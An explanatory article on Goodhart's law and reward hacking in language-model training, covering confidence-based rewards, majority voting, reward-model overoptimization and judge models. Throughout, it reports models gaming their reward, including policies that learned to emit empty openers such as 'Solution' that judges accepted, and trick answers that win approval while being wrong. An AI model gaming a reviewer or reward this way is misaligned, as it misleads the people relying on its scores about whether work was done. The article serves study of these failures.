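# Optimising a model's confidence, a critic's approval or completed steps instead of verified success

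## How a sign of success differs from success

A proxy signal is a measurable quantity that tends to accompany success and that people use in its place. Developers of AI systems rely on such signals because success itself is often slow or expensive to measure. They use many of them to train and guide language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A signal that is a good guide to a model's success today can become a bad one after training has pushed the model to score highly on it.

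A shop's software adds up each customer's monthly invoices, but the total is wrong whenever a customer has returned something. The owner asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix the bug. Several signs may then suggest that the fix worked. The model may be confident, meaning that it gave a high probability to the code it wrote. A judge, a second model whose scores for finished outputs serve as the reward in training, may rate the fix highly. A critic, a model that reviews work at run time, may approve every edit. The owner may like the agent's explanation and click the thumbs-up. The agent may have marked all six steps of its plan as complete, and it may end with a message that the bug is fixed, which it could write just as easily if the bug were still there.

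All of this can happen while the total is still wrong. To find out, somebody has to run the program on invoices that include a refund and compare the result with a total calculated by hand. Verified success is success established by a check like this, which does not depend on the model's opinion or on how the output looks. Such checks usually involve comparing an answer with a known one or running a program.

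Such checks also have limits. A test with one refund does not show what happens with two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), counts even unit tests and mathematics checkers among the proxies, because a checker that tests only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same reward. That is fair, but passing such a check is still much stronger evidence of success than approval or a report of completion. An agent can earn approval and report completion without changing the faulty sum, but it ordinarily has to change the sum to pass the refund test.

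The failure of proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the quantity of money to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's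 paper on the auditing of British universities. In *What Is Goodhart’s Law?* (1999), Steele argues that the law concerns genuine regularities, not spurious ones, and that they fail because they depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones (the false-positive rate). If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, the reviewer accepts 570 of the right answers and 40 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 610 accepted answers, 93% are right. The correlation between approval and correctness is 0.85, and most people would be content to rely on such a reviewer.

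The same two acceptance rates give a much poorer result on hard questions. If the model answers only 5% of 2,000 questions correctly, the reviewer accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Only a third of the accepted answers are right, even before anyone optimises the model for the reviewer's approval.

Suppose the developers now train the model to win the reviewer's approval. The reviewer's 10% false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the model gave before this training. Suppose one in a hundred of those wrong answers, or four in the original thousand answers, was of a kind that the reviewer accepts 90% of the time, for example a fluent explanation with a list of passing tests that nobody ran. Without those four, the false-positive rate would have been 9.2%, a difference few audits would detect. If training leads the model to give this kind of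 answer every time, the reviewer accepts 900 of the next 1,000 answers, and all 1,000 are wrong. Approval has risen from 61% to 90%, and success has fallen from 60% to zero.

The mix of answers has changed, but the reviewer still treats each kind as before. Someone who watches only the approval rate cannot tell this collapse from progress, because a model that had improved from 60% right to 94% right would also have an approval rate of 90%. The reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of tricks, so on questions the model can reliably get right, the trick earns less approval than an ordinary attempt. When the model's accuracy is below about 94%, the trick earns more.

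### Correlation before and after optimisation

A correlation between a signal and success, measured before optimisation, describes the outputs the system was producing at the time. It may not hold for outputs the system almost never produced, and optimisation can make those outputs common. The result is reward hacking, in which the system raises the rewarded signal in ways that do not improve, or that harm, the outcome it stood for.

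Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a stricter definition of reward hacking on this idea. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the base policy is the system's policy before anyone optimises it. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training a system on the exact opposite of what the developer wanted, where the outcome would be bad but the reward was never a proxy. The comparison with the base policy supplies a natural threshold, because a developer whose optimised system does worse than the original would have been better off leaving it alone.

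One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true aim was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed. Under a base policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score, which counts commuting time as a negative, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the original data contained almost no information about whether the correlation holds when cars do.

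The pattern held in all five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. In one, they trained a language model using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as a stand-in for the true reward. Optimising the smaller model's score without restraint lowered the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16. The researchers did not train on the larger model directly because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

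This failure is easily confused with overfitting, but the two are different. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves on what the signal measures, even on new examples, but a better score no longer means it is closer to the goal. In the worked example, new test questions scored by the same reviewer would therefore not reveal the problem.

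The damage depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard developers push or select outputs towards a high value of the signal, either by training for more steps or by comparing more candidates. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against the first. Scores from the second reward model also rose at first, but at around 150,000 training samples the gains on the first stopped carrying over. Moderate pressure had produced real improvement, but further pressure mostly raised the score being optimised. Formal results show that, under certain conditions, how far developers can safely move the model depends on how strongly the signal correlated with success to begin with.

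### How developers apply the pressure

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that assigns probabilities to its outputs this way is called a policy. Developers let the policy produce answers, score each with a number called the reward, and adjust the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. The reward may come from a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that compares the answer with a known solution. The adjustment uses only the reward, so an answer that got its reward by deceiving a reviewer is reinforced as much as one that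 got the same reward by being correct.

Many of the experiments on language models use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, and the method compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

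Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if an answer is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. If five of the eight answers in a group are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29.

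The choice of reward matters most on hard questions. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one of them is a trick answer like the one in the worked example. If the reward comes from checking against the known solution, every reward and every advantage is 0. *RePO* (2025) notes that such a group provides no signal to learn from. If the reward is the reviewer's approval, the reviewer will usually accept the trick answer. If the reviewer rejects the other seven, the trick answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38. A single false positive thus gets more than three times the advantage of a right answer in the easier group. Dividing by the standard deviation causes part of this, because it magnifies differences in groups where nearly all answers get the same reward. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division but learns less from the rare correct answer to a hard question.

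To keep the policy from wandering, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For answers drawn from the new policy, it is the average of

log (probability under the new policy) − log (probability under the starting policy)

and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity, where β is a number that the developers choose. A larger β holds the model closer to its start.

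The penalty is larger for rare behaviour. In the worked example, the special kind made up 4 answers in 1,000. If those odds were the same for every question, always giving that kind would mean a divergence of at least 5.5 (in natural logarithms), while always giving a right answer, from a start of 60%, would mean only 0.5. With β at 0.1, always giving the special kind gains 0.29 in approval, but the penalty of 0.55 outweighs this. Always being right gains 0.34, with a penalty of 0.05. The protection is weaker on hard questions, where right answers are also rare, because the penalty measures distance from the model's old habits and not correctness. In the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-chosen KL penalty turned the fall to 9.16 into a small gain, from 16.37 to 16.81. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)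 reports that some recent training recipes nevertheless leave the penalty out.

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question, a scorer rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With four independent attempts at each ordinary question, the reviewer from the worked example accepts at least one attempt 98% of the time, and the returned answer is right 91% of the time, compared with 60% for a single attempt. The imperfect signal gives a large benefit, but adding more candidates raises accuracy to 93% at most.

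A reviewer who gives scores instead of a yes or no can do more harm. If the special kind of answer gets the highest score, best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the candidates, which happens for 1.6% of questions with four candidates and 98% with a thousand. Training can go further because it makes high-scoring answers more common. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling does.

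## Training a model to be certain

Developers can measure a language model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it already computes to choose its tokens. Rewarding confidence therefore requires only a list of questions, whereas rewarding right answers requires someone to supply those answers, and rewarding working code requires someone to write tests.

There was also good reason to expect this training to work. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and their confident answers are right more often than their hesitant ones. When a model answers the same question many times, its most common answer is usually more likely to be right than a single attempt. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which picking the most confident of several candidates selected good answers, and worked better as the number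 of candidates grew.

That earlier work used confidence to choose among answers from a fixed model. Zhao and colleagues used it as the reward in training, which changes the model and can change how its confidence relates to its correctness. Confidence here means the probabilities the model computes when generating text, not how confident the text sounds.

### Rewards that need no answers

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. If the vocabulary has V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the self-certainty at one position in the answer is

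−(1/V) × [log(V × p₁) + log(V × p₂) + … + log(V × p_V)]

and an answer's score is the average over all its positions. The value is zero when every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. Neither number depends on which of the four tokens is correct. Intuitor samples seven answers to each question and feeds their scores into GRPO in place of the usual reward for being right, so answers with above-average certainty become more probable.

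Other methods reward low entropy. The entropy at one position is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V)

which is highest for uniform probabilities and zero when one token has all the probability. In the four-token example it falls from 0.94 to 0.17. The reward is minus the average entropy over the answer. A close relative, trajectory-level entropy, rewards the average log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved for a simplified kind of policy that self-certainty and both of these rewards all push the policy's entropy down.

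A majority vote measures a model's confidence in whole answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it for test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and a program finds the most frequent final answer. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

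In an early experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 competition problems from a collection called MATH. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems from the same collection, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with the true answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test unlike anything in the training set, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the true answers lowered it to 8.5%.

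Voting produced even larger gains. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 12.9% to 40.2%. The method also worked on models from other families. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH500. After training, a model's single answers could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote.

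Before training with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced mostly repetitive text and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After training on its own certainty, it scored 71.1%. The reward contains no arithmetic, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability but failed to show it.

### How training sharpens a model's answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of TTRL's creators, shows what such rewards do to a model in the long run. They cause sharpening, a shift of probability towards the outputs the model already favoured.

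Their derivation starts from the usual training objective with a KL penalty of strength β, measured here from the policy at the start of the round. A standard result gives the policy that maximises this objective exactly. It multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With a majority-vote reward, the factor is e^(1/β) for answers that match the majority and 1 for all others. If the majority answer had probability p before the round, its probability afterwards is

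p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of the majority answer divided by the probability of all other answers. Each fully converged round multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), whether or not the majority answer is right. With β = 1, that factor is about 2.72. If the model initially gives the majority answer 40% of the time, the odds start at 0.67 and grow to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three rounds. The answer's probability rises to 64%, 83% and 93%.

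He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if that answer stays the same from round to round and each update makes some progress. Real training takes one small step per round instead of converging fully, so they also checked the prediction on four problems, sampling 1,024 answers at each step. The leading answer's share started between 7% and 15% on each problem and exceeded 98% after 50 steps.

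The compounding depends on measuring each round's penalty from the previous round's policy. If the penalty is always measured from the original model, as in Intuitor, a β of 1 would let the 40% answer rise to 64% but no further. But Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.005. At that value, a single converged round multiplies the odds by e^200, so the penalty does almost nothing to stop sharpening, whichever model it is measured from.

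Sharpening can still raise accuracy a great deal. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 out of 100 questions, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one in a fifth of its attempts. A single attempt is then right 38% of the time. Training the model to always give its most common answer raises accuracy to 60%, although it has learned no new mathematics. However, the model now always gets the other 40 questions wrong, whereas before training a few retries could produce the right answer.

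The result therefore depends on how often the most common answer is right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it is not always right, especially on complex reasoning tasks. A vote can also go wrong by chance. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a single wrong one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins outright in about 17% of votes among eight samples, but in only about 4% of votes among 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the case in which the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. Taking more samples reduces sampling error, but when the most probable answer is wrong, it makes that answer win more consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop,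 in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and so gains a larger share of the next vote. Its remedy is to check answers with outside tools before counting them.

### A model that becomes right and then wrong

Majority voting can only entrench an answer that is already common. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that rewarding self-certainty can also make a rare answer dominant.

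An imaginary model answers one question by choosing among three branches. It takes a common wrong branch with probability 0.80, the correct branch with probability 0.19 and a rare wrong branch with probability 0.01. The text it then writes adds 0 to its self-certainty on the common wrong branch, 1 on the correct branch and 2 on the rare wrong branch. Before training, this added certainty predicts correctness very well, with a correlation of 0.89.

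Training on self-certainty multiplies each branch's starting probability by e^(θ × added certainty), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. θ starts at zero and grows during training. When θ reaches 1, the three factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The table shows how the model changes from there.

| θ | Common wrong branch | Correct branch | Rare wrong branch | Average self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
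| 0 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 0.67 |
| 2.19 | 24.2% | 51.5% | 24.2% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 9.2% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 25.3% | 72.7% | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 3.21 |

At first the correct branch takes probability from the common wrong one, which has the lowest certainty. The chance of a correct answer peaks at 51.5%. By then the rare wrong branch is no longer negligible, and it takes over because it has the highest certainty. The chance of a correct answer then falls towards zero while average self-certainty rises without limit. (The average dips slightly at the start because the choice among branches briefly becomes more even.) If the model always takes its most probable branch, its answer changes from wrong to right at θ = 1.44 and back to wrong at θ = 2.94.

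The reward's ranking of the branches never changes. The correlation was high at the start because almost all of the model's mistakes were hesitant ones, and it had barely sampled the confident mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified heavily to get a solvable model, and they left out the KL penalty. A strong enough penalty would stop the drift at some point, but choosing one that stops it near peak accuracy requires knowing where that peak is, which can't be determined from certainty.

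### What happened in longer training runs

Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on the 7,500 MATH problems and tested them every 20 steps. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
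| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Two of the models improved until about step 20 and ended below their starting point. The instruction-tuned model only got worse. The model specialised in mathematics kept improving, which fits the idea that sharpening helps where a model's most probable answers are mostly right. Token entropy was a better reward for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B reached 79.8% on MATH500 at step 60 and had lost only a point by step 80, but on the harder 2025 AIME problems it rose from 50% to 61.5% by step 20, then fell to 30.8% by step 80. With the same reward, training of Qwen2.5-3B collapsed before step 40.

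Even the early improvement was less than it seemed. When Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by answer and format, 291 contained the right answer before training, but 31 of those did not present it in the required form. By step 20, correctly formatted right answers had risen from 260 to 288, while right answers of any format had gone from 291 to 289. Training had taught the model to present answers it could already find. By step 40 the total had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, which from its own breakdown is the number of wrong answers.)

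Zhang and colleagues explain both phases by how much the model reconsiders its work. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B correctly worked out that a product of sines was 9/256, but it kept checking by other methods until it ran out of space without giving a final answer, so some extra certainty would have helped. After 80 steps of entropy training, the same model reduced a polynomial correctly, then added the coefficients 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13 and did not check the sum. Under self-certainty training, words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps" fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the model's reasoning text.

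He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority vote as the reward. For a while the model matched or beat one trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy on three competition tests fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question across five confidence-based rewards, and performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

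The five rewards failed in three different ways:

- Accuracy declined gradually under self-certainty and majority voting, which lasted longest.
- Answers became very short when the reward was the probability of the whole answer. That probability is a product over tokens, so ten tokens at 90% each score 0.35, and a hundred score 0.00003.
- Text became repetitive under the two entropy rewards, because a model can predict a phrase it has just written several times with near certainty, which lowers the average entropy.

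Only the gradual decline looks like a model becoming too sure of its mathematics. The short answers and the repetitive answers score well because of how the formula is calculated, and He and colleagues expect that averaging over length would largely prevent the short ones.

To test whether training corrects a model's mistakes or only makes it more confident in them, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more confident in its original answer.

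How soon training failed depended heavily on the model. Under majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size with further training in reasoning stayed accurate throughout. He et al. found that models that take longer to fail also gain more from later training on true answers, so a short, deliberately harsh run could help developers choose a base model. Measuring collapse by their definition requires true answers, although they describe the test as needing none. They define collapse as the point where the vote-based rewards match the true ones less than 1% of the time.

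The most severe failures occurred when Lu and colleagues trained models with Intuitor. Qwen3-1.7B reached 73.4% on the MATH test problems at step 30. At step 80 its accuracy was zero, while its average self-certainty had risen from 55.0 to 61.5. Accuracy also fell to zero with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses delayed the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it, with final accuracies of 0%, 3% and 15% respectively. Rewarding only the two most certain answers in each group of eight gave a higher peak of 75.9%, but accuracy ended at 6%. These were single runs, and in another of the paper's comparisons accuracy with Intuitor fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%, so total collapse is possible but not typical.

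In one example, a model trained with Intuitor was more certain late in training, when it made an error, than earlier, when it answered correctly. The question asked for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, and then for the sum of the proper divisors of that sum. The earlier version answered correctly with a self-certainty of 93.7. The later version computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but listed the divisors as 1, 2, 4 and 71, and checked the list repeatedly without noticing that 142 was missing. Its self-certainty was 101.6.

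The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on cybersecurity questions. Training with Intuitor on 3,000 questions without answers raised the model's average accuracy on three security tests and one general test from 39.8% to 49.4%. But of all the trained versions whose accuracy and certainty they tracked through training, this one finished with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy. The average rose to 54.1% when they added 100 verified worked solutions and relied on them more whenever the model's confidence failed to build as it reasoned.

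### Small datasets and selective feedback

Certainty rewards are much safer when the model trains on few questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of DAPO-17k, for 600 steps each. Subsets of 32 and 128 problems caused no collapse, while subsets of 512 or more consistently did. The difference between 32 and 512 held in all three repetitions. With 32 problems, the policy ended at a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the starting model, about half the divergence with 512. Small subsets are probably safer because the model can become certain about a few dozen questions without changing how it answers the rest.

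Test-time training usually involves small sets of problems, which helps explain TTRL's good results. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of a 2023 American competition, accuracy rose and stayed up on those problems and on the separate 2024 AIME. The method is useful for someone with a fixed list of questions and no answer key.

In another experiment, which complicates this explanation, he and his colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. During training, the majority answer was soon wrong on all of them, so every reward of 1 went to a wrong answer. The model still improved on two other competition tests. Training on wrong answers evidently helped for a reason unrelated to those answers, perhaps because it made the model commit to a conclusion on problems where its majority answer was right.

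For larger training sets, Lu and colleagues tried to make the reward for confidence harder to earn. An answer's average self-certainty can be high because the model is extremely certain of a few parts, so their method, selective internal feedback, compares the whole profile of values. It sorts the self-certainty values of an answer's tokens from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows of 100 tokens. One answer beats another if it is ahead in at least eight of the ten windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question. The method ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which all the rewards are equal.

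Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over 12 tests of mathematics and science. They took the figures for selective feedback from the end of training and those for the other methods from each run's best checkpoint, which gave the other methods an advantage.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | TTRL | Selective feedback | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
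| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |

On both Qwen models, a reward based only on the model's own certainty beat training on the true answers. It also kept its gains, and in a comparison of filtering methods, accuracy under selective feedback fell only from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7%. With the ordinary Intuitor reward and filtering by length alone, accuracy ended at 65.2%, so excluding short answers does not explain the result.

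However, the runs were short. One pass through MATH took 115 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable voting runs lasted until about step 1,000. Selective feedback outlasted Intuitor, which collapsed well before step 115 in the same paper, but nobody has shown that the method would remain stable through ten times as much training. The reward still measures only how certain one answer is relative to others, so in the three-branch example, a wrong branch that is more certain at every level would win these comparisons too.

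### Random rewards and Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that even random rewards can raise the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, which makes it harder to interpret the result that confidence rewards outperformed rewards based on true answers. A random reward is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so any gain must come from abilities the model already had or from side effects of the training procedure. A rising score on such a model is therefore weak evidence that the reward identified good answers.

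This applies to the two models on which selective feedback beat true answers. It also applies to He and colleagues' experiments with small datasets, including the one with wrong majority answers, since they too used a Qwen model. Lu and colleagues tested Intuitor with responses discarded at random, but Intuitor still rewards the most certain of the responses that remain. A closer test would assign rewards at random while keeping the same filters and number of steps. If random rewards came close to 39.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the certainty profiles would explain little of the improvement.

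Random rewards do not fully explain the results either. Intuitor, TTRL and training on true answers all used the same Qwen models and did worse than selective feedback, so the choice of reward and filter evidently mattered. TTRL also produced large gains outside the Qwen family. Besides the Llama result, it raised Mistral-Nemo-Instruct's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 51.0%.

The Llama row in the table is more informative, because the models known to improve under random rewards are Qwen models. Llama gained 2.9 points from training on true answers, 2.4 from TTRL, 1.5 from selective feedback and 0.2 from Intuitor.

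## Training a model to satisfy a judge model

Developers can't use a model's confidence to detect wrong answers it is confident in. They can instead have another model, called a judge, score the answers, and use that score as the reward. Judges make it possible to train on essays, medical advice and other work that no simple program can grade.

Judge models also help in mathematics, where programs that compare an answer with a known solution often reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5π instead of 90°. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such programs missed 14% of correct answers on average. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0% on six mathematics tests. Training raised its score to 55.0% with the program alone, and to 57.3% when a small language model rechecked every answer the program rejected.

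### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimise a judge's score too far. The judges were reward models like those used in RLHF. Paying people to grade every stage of every experiment would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

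The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold score is zero at the start. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With a larger α, the gold score rises more steeply at first, and with a larger β, it starts to decline earlier.

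With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 150 candidates per question, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.72 times that distance. Reinforcement learning can cover such distances because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

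Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Like stopping early, a KL penalty could keep the policy from going past the peak, but at any given divergence it did not improve the gold score.

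Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected true gain is then

gain in proxy score × variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the true score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so this kind of noise cannot cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

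*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats a language-model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, where the bias includes a preference for long or flattering answers. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias instead of the quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears without a reward model, when developers train a policy directly on preference comparisons.

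In these experiments, the gold model's scores stood in for the truth, so an answer that exploited a weakness shared by the proxy and the gold model counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want.

### Empty answers that judges accept

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how one of their own training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting it.

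The researchers then gave ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, to several judges on five sets of questions. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The last column of the table shows how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

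| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response and dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge model that agreed well with people on ordinary responses could still accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than the 7B version did, but accepted five times as many empty responses. Model size did not reliably predict false positives either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they rose between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

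Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B judge's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions worked much better in mathematics. It cut the 72B judge's false positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the judge could then only compare the response with the correct answer. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to understand the answer in such cases.

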